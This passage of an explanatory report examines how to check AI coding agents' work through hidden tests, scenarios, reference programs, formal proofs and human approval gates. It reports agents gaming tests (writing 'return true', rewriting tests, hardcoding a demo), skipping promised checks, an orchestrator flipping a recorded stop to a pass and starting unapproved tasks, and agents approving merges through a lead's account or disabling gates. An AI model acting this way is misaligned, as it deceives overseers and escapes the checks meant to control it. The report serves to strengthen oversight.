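These are averages over the 13 configurations. Giving the tester the description along with the code helped only slightly, because the tester could still take the expected answer from the faulty code. Measurements inside three open-weight models fit this explanation. The models gave misguided tests a higher probability when their input contained the faulty code than when it contained the fixed code, and bug-finding tests a lower one.

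A tester with neither the code nor a description had to guess, so hiding the code was not enough. Only about 57% of its tests passed on either version of the program, compared with 81% of tests written from a description.

Asking the model to look for mistakes before it wrote the description gave the best results. The same search helped much less when the tester could still see the code while writing tests, finding bugs in 54 methods instead of 87. The best approach also slightly raised the share of tests that failed on both versions, from about 16% to 18%.

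A description of faulty code can still repeat the bug. One faulty method inserted text into a web page without escaping the special characters, which can break the page or let an attacker add code. The ordinary description treated escaping as the caller's job, and all three relevant tests treated the faulty behavior as correct. The description written after a search for faults made escaping the method's own job, and five tests caught the bug. Two people checked the descriptions from two models and found that, even after the search, 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's preserved the original bug.

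A correct description of a method's behavior isn't enough to catch a bug, because the test also needs an input that triggers it. Gemini described the right behavior for 198 methods, but its tests found the bug in only 80 of them.

These descriptions came from the code and the model's general knowledge, so they could not include a rule that exists only in one company's specification. A team that has the specification should give it to the tester and withhold the code while the tester decides what results to expect.

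### Tests written from the specification

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much the specification helps a tester that never sees the code. For each of eight small Python tasks, a model wrote programs from a short request that left out some of the rules, such as what to do with invalid input. A hand-written test suite that no model had seen showed that 30 of the 48 programs were faulty. Another model wrote its own tests under several conditions.

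| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests allowed | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to divide the task into parts first | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to try invalid and unusual inputs | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

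The information in the specification mattered far more than its format or the number of tests. When told to try unusual inputs, the tester tried the obvious ones, such as asking for page zero of a list, but usually missed others. For example, one function keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. It should reject a lower limit that is above the upper one, but the tester caught a failure to do so in only two of six programs.

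A tester without the specification also invented rules. In three trickier tasks, tests written from the request rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while tests written from the specification rejected none. Invented rules cause harm when an agent repairs the program to satisfy them. One task required the program to leave out zero units when writing a length of time, so one hour became "1h." The tester expected "1h 0m 0s," and the repairs moved the programs toward that answer.

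A stronger method that didn't use the specification did almost as well at detection. Its tester tried many random inputs and checked general properties, such as whether a sorted list was in order, and caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs. But two of its 15 sets of checks rejected the correct reference program because the tester treated "IIII" as an invalid Roman numeral, although the specification allowed it.

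In the password-reset example, giving the tester the specification would likewise supply a rule that the coder never received. But the models that wrote the programs in the experiment might have avoided many of the faults if they had received the rules too. Haeri and Ghelichi also chose tasks whose requests hid important cases. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid programs, so the tests had no faults to catch.

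Hamidi and colleagues got much weaker results from a similar idea. They took test inputs that had already triggered a fault, hid the faulty program and asked a model to supply the expected answers from the task description. In the best case, involving GPT-5-mini's programs for one benchmark, the corrected suites detected 28.6% of the faults, up from 1%, although the original suites had triggered 77% of them. The model therefore supplied the right answer for well under half of the faults whose triggering input it was given.

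Differences between the studies probably explain most of the gap. Hamidi and colleagues kept only the hardest fault in each task and used benchmark descriptions, which need not contain a rule for every unusual input. Haeri and Ghelichi gave the tester exactly the rules that the request had left out. The weaker results are also odd. Detection improved only for suites chosen by mutation testing, which scores a suite by the small artificial faults it catches. It did not change for suites chosen by coverage, although better expected answers should help any suite that runs the right inputs. The 30% ceiling is therefore a warning about relying on descriptions, but a poor estimate of what a complete specification could do.

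### Tests that share the author's blind spots

If the tester is also a language model, its tests may mostly cover mistakes that models predict. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this on 1,840 programming contest problems, each with about 37 wrong programs that people had submitted. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, a test suite often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and it caught all of them for fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily.

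The researchers also took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark that relies on model-generated tests, and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

In the analysis, models' mistakes were more tightly clustered than people's, and tests written by models missed people's mistakes more often. A team of agents has to catch agents' mistakes, so the more relevant result is that the models passed their own tests, presumably because their misunderstandings carried over into the tests.

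Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value. If p is the average chance that one test exposes a fault and ρ is the correlation between tests, Ma and colleagues estimate the most that any number of tests can achieve as:

maximum detection ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.2, the limit is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Twenty independent tests of the same strength would expose about 99% of faults. The formula is an approximation because the correlation between tests, like that between reviewers, does not determine how many faults they all miss. But detection in the experiments did level off below 100% as the number of tests grew.

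Agents can still be very good at choosing test inputs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent chose up to 50 inputs for each of 41 new contest problems to expose faulty programs that had passed the published sample tests. It caught 95.2% of these programs, while the strongest existing method caught 80.9%. This fits Hamidi and colleagues' results, in which models found revealing inputs much more often than they identified the correct output.

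### What a passing self-test predicts

Several studies have compared agents' own tests with hidden tests, which the agents could not see. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests for the new feature also passed only 52.7% of the time. That figure fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, probably because the agents were unknowingly building on faulty code.

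The agents' own tests barely distinguished good work from bad. At stages where attempts had different outcomes, 52.9% of the attempts that passed their self-tests also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that failed their self-tests. The study also found that even self-tests aimed at every listed criterion could miss what the specification asked for.

A project's existing tests give modestly better evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B had repaired real software and passed some test it chose itself. Its repairs passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when it had run the file or module where those tests belonged, and 60% of the time when it had run other tests from the project or only a script of its own.

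A hidden test can also reject a program for reasons that would not matter to a user. In *FeatureArc*, 18.1% of the failed stages failed because the hidden tests did not compile with the agent's code, most often because of a missing name or a wrong type of input or output. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did 4–5 percentage points better on later requests when tests for earlier requests were visible in the project, partly because those tests revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed. A fair hidden test should therefore depend only on details that the specification gives.

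### Scenarios hidden from the coding agents

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has built a development process around hidden checks. Its AI team decided in 2025 that people would neither write nor review code. The company's chief technology officer recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) that agents soon learned to pass narrow tests by writing "return true," which reports success without doing the work. If a test was stored beside the code, agents could also rewrite the test to match the code.

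The team's answer was to write scenarios, which describe how somebody would use the finished product from start to finish, and often to store them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to testing by an outside quality-assurance team. Because much of StrongDM's software itself contains agents and can behave differently each time, a model judges the runs, and the team calculates a score:

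satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

For the password-reset program, someone would write a scenario in which a user resets a password on a shared computer, and ten minutes later another person opens the same email and tries to reset it again. The program must refuse the second attempt. The faulty program would allow it and so fail the scenario, whatever names its code used. But an average can hide that failure. If this were one of 200 equally frequent scenarios and the program passed the rest, satisfaction would still be 99.5%. A team therefore needs to treat some rules as conditions that every run must meet.

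Hiding the scenarios also makes it harder for agents to build something that passes the check without meeting the request. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents for a library, a package of code for use in other programs. Agents without access to the tests built less of the library than requested. When agents could use the tests while they worked, they passed them by putting the behavior they checked directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library unused or missing.

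Once a team has used a hidden test for repairs, it needs a new one for the next version. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a method for building agents from tests that normally keeps 30–60% of the tests hidden. In production use, the method reveals any hidden test that fails so that the system can fix the problem. That is a sensible way to repair a fault, but the revealed test no longer shows whether the program works on cases it was not built to pass.

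The method also assumes that the scenarios and the judge are independent of the coding agents. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM uses the same kind of technology to write the code and to judge it, so the judge may miss what the coding agents miss. This objection is strongest when the judge has to decide for itself what would satisfy a user, and weaker when a scenario states the required outcome, as in the shared-computer case. StrongDM says people define the scenarios, but McCarthy also shows a tool for curating synthetic ones, so models apparently draft at least some.

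The same concern applies to the services that StrongDM's software connects to, such as Slack and Google Docs. Agents built copies of these services, largely from the public documentation, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour. If the agents misread the documentation in the same way when building the copy and the product, the product would pass its tests against the copy but fail with the real service. According to Willison, the team reduced this risk by requiring the copies to work with popular public client libraries that other people had written for the real services. McCarthy doesn't say how many defects the scenarios caught or missed, so StrongDM's experience illustrates the method without showing how well it works.

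### Comparison with a reference program

A reference program solves the oracle problem by calculating the expected answer. The team runs the new program and the reference on the same inputs and investigates any difference. The Bun port had such a reference, and Knight and Leveson used the same method to count failures in their students' programs.

On one set of contest problems, Ma and colleagues compared test suites whose expected answers came from a model with suites that took them from a correct reference solution. The suites with model answers exposed every known wrong program for 11.3% of the problems, and the reference-based suites did so for 23.4%. The suites also used different inputs, so the reference may not account for the whole gain. A reference solution also can't expose a bug that no test input triggers, which is why the reference-based suites still missed at least one wrong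 program on most problems.

Haeri and Ghelichi used established Python software as a reference in some later experiments. Testers working only from a short request often guessed wrongly about cases it did not mention. Their tests rejected correct programs 68% of the time for tasks based on Python's standard library and 100% of the time for tasks based on a packaging tool. An existing program can thus supply many small decisions that nobody wrote down.

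If the company in the password-reset example were replacing an older service, the team could send the same requests to both services and compare the responses. The test would have to use the same link twice, because only on the second use would the old service refuse the link and the new one accept it. The comparison would miss the flaw if the old service also accepted used links.

A program that differs from its reference may still be correct. Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a defect in a reference solution would make a correct program look faulty, and Ron and colleagues' unclear angle showed that a program and its reference can follow different permissible readings. A new feature may have no reference. The team could have an agent write one, but if that agent also worked from the shortened plan, both programs would accept the link twice and agree, as they would in a vote among versions.

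### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tests. In formal verification, somebody states the required property precisely in mathematics, and a person or model writes a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then examines each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that formal verification suits language models well. A model may invent nonsense, but nobody has to trust it, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the agent try again.

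This work now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. A proof checker can verify them, though few people could review that much text.

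The project also addressed the oracle problem by reusing the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

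The guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but their output could still be wrong. The program with the reusable password-reset link would pass, because it accepts the second password without crashing.

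Proving that a program does the right thing requires a statement of what the right thing is. Claude did this in one case by proving that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression format, follows the published standard, OpenNET reports. For the password-reset program, the statement might require that, for every link L and every possible sequence of requests:

- accepted(L) ≤ 1
- if the program accepts L at time t, then t − sent(L) ≤ 30 minutes

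Here accepted(L) is the number of password changes the program allows with link L, and sent(L) is the time the program emailed L. The faulty program could not be proved to meet the first condition, because two requests with the same link are enough to violate it. But if an agent wrote the statement from the plan, the statement would include only the second condition, and there could be a valid proof that the faulty program meets it.

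Both conditions together are still not enough, because a program that refuses every link satisfies them, much as "return true" satisfies a narrow test. The statement needs a third condition, that the program accepts a valid link the first time somebody uses it within 30 minutes.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a mistake in the trusted definitions that weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version claimed in the company's paper, even though the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the definitions and theorems easier for people to inspect.

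A team can also stop the agent that writes a proof from quietly changing the statement it has to prove. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes keeping the theorem statements for a collection of AI-written proofs in a separate directory and using two tools to check that the finished proofs match them. This protects the statements from later changes, but somebody still has to check that the original statements are right.

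### When the standard is wrong

A check independently verifies a team's work only if its standard comes from outside the team. A test based on the team's own plan is not independent, even if it is stored in another directory or given to another model.

| Check | How it would catch the reusable link | How the planner's mistake could enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | It opens a link twice and expects a refusal | The tester works from the plan or the program |
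| Hidden scenario | A second person tries the used link and must fail | An agent drafts the scenarios from the plan |
| Reference program | The old program refuses the second use | An agent writes the reference from the plan |
| Proof | The statement allows one accepted reset per link | An agent translates the plan into mathematics |

When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input from the specification, their tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs instead of all 30. The other 24 passed every test with nothing to indicate that a rule was missing, so for a team the failure would be silent. Haeri and Ghelichi nevertheless describe the decline as graceful, on the grounds that the remaining tests were still accurate and no failure was silent.

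They also added a wrong rule that described the faulty behavior as correct. The tests still caught all 30 programs, but only because the correct rule was there too, and 15 of the 87 tests now expected a wrong answer. If the wrong rule had been the only one, a test based on it would have passed the faulty behavior.

The same happens when the person who wants the software makes the mistake. If the company wrote "30 hours" where it meant 30 minutes, an accurate test would pass when a day-old link worked, a scenario would count the link's acceptance as a success, and a proof could establish that every day-old link is accepted. Comparison with an older program might reveal a difference, but not which behavior the company wanted. If the older program had followed the same document, there would be no difference to find.

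Ambiguity is slightly easier to catch, because some checks force the writer to choose a meaning. Anyone who writes the proof statement for the password-reset program has to define when the 30 minutes start, and may then notice that the specification does not. An agent that notices can ask the company which start time it meant. If an agent picks one without asking, it may correctly prove that the program does something the company did not want.

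## When do approval gates and human checkpoints change the outcome?

A human checkpoint changes the outcome when the person can supply something the agents lack, such as a missing requirement, and the agents cannot continue without it. The largest measured gains come from questions that agents ask before writing code. There is much less evidence that approving finished changes helps. People often read those changes quickly, and in at least one company an agent submitted many of the approvals.

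A gate is a point that work may not pass until it meets a stated condition. A human checkpoint is a gate where that condition is a person's decision.

### What each checkpoint can reveal

| What the person checks | What the check can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A missing, unclear or mistaken requirement | Everything the agents do afterwards |
| Plan | A requirement that the planner dropped or misread, or a feature nobody requested | Coding mistakes and steps that the agents later skip |
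| Each code change | A coding mistake or an unrequested addition | A requirement that nobody implemented |
| Finished product | Wrong or missing behavior, if the person tries the right case | Rare faults and skipped steps that leave no trace in the product |

In the password-reset example, a person who compared the plan with the specification could have noticed, before any code existed, that the plan left out the requirement that a link work only once. Someone reading the code change would see a correct time check and would have to remember the single-use requirement. Someone trying the finished product would have to open the same link twice to find the error. All three people could miss a skipped security scan.

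The usefulness of a plan checkpoint also depends on what the agent puts in the plan. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked what agents had worked out before coding against a validated list of points. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and testing. Codex and OpenCode scored lower and showed the same pattern of decline. A person approving such a plan would learn which files the agent intends to change, but the plan would often leave out the constraints it intends to follow.

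Reading the code can reveal problems that tests miss. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes agents translating a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. One file defined four types of number with different precision, and the specification did not cover how to translate them. In two of three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent gave each one an actual C++ type. In the third, and in all three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote a plain integer instead. Every version passed the tests because the translated code never used these definitions, but the integers could mislead anyone who used them later.

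### Questions before building

Agents can help repair an incomplete specification by asking questions about it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a model that had the full requirements. Another model checked the client's replies for accuracy. The agent then had to build the software without further contact with the client, and a task counted as complete only if the software passed every acceptance test.

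| What the agent received | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks completed, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the incomplete and complete requirements for Luna and 52% for Flash. Part of this gain probably comes from the tests, which ran each program through a fixed interface. An agent that couldn't ask about the expected inputs and outputs might fail even if it understood the client's business. The simulated client was also unusually helpful because it was always available and knew every requirement, whereas a real client may not have decided on them all yet.

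Asking questions did not prevent every failure. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, completed 67% of the tasks after asking its questions, and both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks even when they had the complete requirements. When the client had fully explained a requirement that was missing from the request, the models still described it incorrectly 2.8–6.4% of the time.

One round of questions at the start may also be too early for some requirements. Li and colleagues examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, although the timestamps do not show whether the freelancer had started building by then.

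The agents in *SWE-Clar* had instructions to clarify important details. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions and may also ask about things the requirements already settle. A team that wants its agents to ask questions should therefore probably make asking a required step before coding.

### What structured plan review changed

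People often review plans superficially. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *WAYPOINT*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let plans through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could easily undo the change. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

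Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a code editor extension, to make a coding agent's plans easier to question. The agent has to write down what it will leave out, what it assumes and on what evidence, and why it made any unusual decisions. It also lists criteria for finishing each phase. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion. The agent revises the plan after each round of feedback until the developer accepts it.

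Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager they had not worked with before, using Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents later built all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
| Those about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
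| Those about required behavior | 7 | 15 |
| Those about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Average time to build the feature | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of building it | $3.29 | $4.15 |
| Developers' commitments that the agent kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers sent plans back for revision 21 times in each condition, but with Waypoint more of their requests concerned the software itself. One developer asked that deleted bookmarks stay in the trash for 30 days and that the program show how many days remained, and the agent built both features. Review was still selective, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer made no substantive comment.

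The last row of the table covers commitments that developers added during review and that were in the accepted plan, where Felder and colleagues could check the outcome. Agents broke seven of these in the ordinary mode. Six of the seven concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small steps, much like the skipped steps in Podivilov and colleagues' session records. One developer had the original request copied into the plan so that the agent would compare the finished work with every requirement, but the agent never did.

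Agents may have kept more commitments with Waypoint for reasons other than better review. The extension also told the agent that built the feature to check each criterion and attach evidence, and the two groups contained different kinds of commitments. A fairer test would give the same accepted plan to agents with and without those instructions.

All 32 finished programs passed all the main tests, which covered the requested features, and so did 16 programs that agents built without any plan. By that measure, plan review only added time and cost. But the tests covered only server code, so one program from the ordinary mode passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile interfaces. The tests also could not check for extra requirements that individual developers had added, such as the countdown in the trash.

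Developers rated their willingness to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for an ordinary plan, but they did not score significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. Three questions may have been too few to detect a real improvement in understanding, or a well-organized plan may make people more confident without helping them understand it much better. That would be a problem if they then read the code less carefully. One of the practitioners interviewed earlier barely reviewed finished code after seeing the plan.

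### Gates that an agent can and cannot override

An agent can ignore a rule in its prompt, but not one that other software enforces. If a team wants a person to approve every merge, it can tell the orchestrator to wait for approval, but the orchestrator then judges whether the rule applies and whether anyone has satisfied it. The team can instead set the code repository to block unapproved merges, and deny agents permission to change that setting or approve merges themselves. The repository then blocks unapproved merges even when the orchestrator's judgment is wrong.

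*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) audits a workflow that relied almost entirely on instructions. Abdo and Brom had used it with Claude Code on nine projects and parts of projects, including a Fortran solver, several Python programs and two book revisions. A person had to approve the specification, plan and task list in turn. Each coding agent then received one task and a list of the files it could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project folder with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop work if it found a change that no task had declared.

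The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped work because of them in four. Six of the 11 came from a program that synced files with cloud storage, and three were edits that Abdo and Brom had requested or authorized partway through. Only one came from a coding agent acting on its own initiative, and the orchestrator stopped work that time. The low number of stops is therefore weak evidence that the orchestrator let dangerous changes through.

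The orchestrator's other decisions are more worrying. It once recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the orchestrator continued to the next block. It also recorded some undeclared changes as clean.

In another case, the orchestrator asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter. It took an ambiguous reply as permission and added four tasks to a list that Abdo and Brom had already approved. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but it had no power to stop the work. The orchestrator edited the tasks and started the work within two minutes without asking, and Abdo and Brom later had it reversed.

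The audit can't show how many bad changes the instructions prevented, because Abdo and Brom did not run the same projects without them. They also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analyzed logs it had written itself.

Dhruv and colleagues' translation project offers a more direct comparison of instructions and enforcement. In both versions, one agent wrote code, with a limit of 30 model calls per pass, and another reviewed it. In one version, a program called CodeScribe counted the calls and enforced the limit. In the other, Claude Code had only a prompt stating the rules. Its code-writing agents often exceeded the limit, and one reached 67 calls, while no agent exceeded it under CodeScribe.

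Enforcing the limit did not noticeably reduce the agents' output. With Opus 5 in both versions, CodeScribe's agents finished 12–15 files per run at about $1 each, while agents given the limit only in their prompts finished 13 and 15 files at $1.88 and $1.18 each. The lower cost may have other causes, since CodeScribe also managed the models' tools and stored context differently.

A limit on calls stops an agent from running indefinitely, but it doesn't show that the code is right. To check the code, Dhruv and colleagues compared each translated file with the original program's results and had people approve the files in small groups. Agents could not open another group while three finished groups were waiting for approval, or while a waiting group contained a failed file. Under CodeScribe, agents could read the approvals but not change them. This kind of rule keeps agents from getting far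 ahead of their reviewers, but it leaves them idle when the reviewers are busy.

### Who approved the change?

Even an enforced gate may not show that a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes what happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software, where Manji is technical lead. While preparing for a security audit, the company required every change to its main code to pass a set of tests and be approved from an account other than the author's.

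From October 3 to October 16, 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting automatic updates. All of them satisfied the rule, but for 71 (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's GitHub account. In 57 of those 71 cases, the change itself also had markers of an agent's work. GitHub recorded the agents' approvals as ordinary ones from the technical lead.

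The GitHub record shows the account, verdict, time and code version, but not who made the decision. Sometimes an agent passed on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to an agent that had reviewed the change. Both produced the same entry, and Manji kept no record of which was which. The 71 approvals therefore don't establish that a human decision was missing in every case. A person may not have read the code closely for all of the other 192 either, because one of the company's two engineers also used agents to read changes and draft reviews.

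The gate also had gaps, since agents could sometimes turn off its enforcement or merge changes in places it did not cover.

Manji asked both engineers when their reviews had mattered. Both said their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real financial data or extreme values. One had found a test that failed in three of five local runs although the automatic checks had passed. They found it less useful to confirm what the automatic checks had already shown, or to read the changes "like a model would," as one engineer put it. Two engineers are a very small sample, and they were answering their technical lead, but their answers fit the evidence that independent checks need an outside standard.

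The gate also could not account for conditions that engineers attached to their approvals. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and the company merged both changes without the fix. Manji recommends requesting changes instead of approving with conditions.

Manji also recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts no agent can use. Agents also should not have permission to change the gate. These measures would show that a person submitted the approval, but not how carefully they read the change.

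### How closely do people review agents' code?

There is little controlled evidence on how many defects human reviewers catch in agent-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of how people review AI-generated changes as future work.

Related experiments address narrower questions. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. The label made them take longer but not look more closely. This isolates the effect of the label but does not show how many of an agent's actual mistakes people would notice. In another controlled study, cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), expert developers received reviews written by a language model. They found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

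Reviewers may become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last.

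Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain this better than growing trust in reliable agents, but they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same months, which rules out a general turn toward leniency but is also consistent with the agents improving. The rise followed each person's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against the agents simply having improved. Counting the defects that reviewers missed would give a much clearer answer.

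Many changes never reach a human reviewer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that agents did much of the reviewing when there was any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more human involvement in open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use were formally reviewed by another person, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between contributors. However, fewer than 30% of pull requests from people running fleets of agents were formally reviewed by another person.

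A survey that the publisher LeadDev released in November 2026 suggests that companies are short of reviewers. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging | 82% |
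| They understand the intent of a change but not every detail | 58% |
| The organization relies on AI coding agents to review code they wrote | 47% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the architecture | 18% |

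These are opinions about workplaces, not measurements of review, and a shortage of reviewers helps CodeRabbit sell its product. Still, they suggest that "manual review" often means less than reading and understanding each line. AI reviewers don't necessarily relieve the pressure. In a separate survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up, although they thought it helped with quality and speed. But developers under the most pressure may also be the most likely to use AI for review, which could hide a benefit.

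### The case for less human review

If people cannot read every change carefully, requiring them to approve everything may spread their attention too thin. AI reviewers are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. People had caught half of these bugs before the merge and half only afterwards. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments. An agent using Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

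Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge. If human reviewers had approved those changes, an AI reviewer might have caught many of the bugs they missed. But the test does not compare people and agents fairly, because it includes only bugs that somebody eventually found and does not count false alarms. The agent also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. On private code from a large company, agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

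How much review a change needs depends on what could go wrong. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that a solo developer with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old business system face very different risks. A rough calculation makes the same point. Let p be the chance that a change contains a fault that other checks missed, c the chance that a person would catch it, and L the time the company would lose if it got through. Human review saves time on average if:

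p × c × L > time spent on review

Suppose 2% of changes still contain a fault, and a reviewer would catch half of those faults. If an undetected fault takes one hour to repair, reviewing a change saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, so a five-minute review is not worthwhile. If the repair takes 100 hours, the same review saves an average of an hour. The calculation leaves out other benefits of review, such as teaching people how the code works, and harms not measured by repair time, such as stolen data.

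Some companies already divide changes in this way. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for review have their changes sent to a human reviewer until their record improves. CodeRabbit profits from automated review, but its policy does include a way to correct sorting mistakes. StrongDM goes further. Nobody there reviews code, and the company relies on hidden scenarios instead.

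Choosing which changes to leave unread may also be better than leaving it to chance. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests they merged without any review rose by 31.3%. In Osmani's account, this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing.

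Sorting changes by risk can still fail, since 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey thought reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention. The password-reset change would probably get that attention, because Gill would send changes to authorization rules to an engineer who owns that code. But without the original specification, that engineer could still miss the reusable link.
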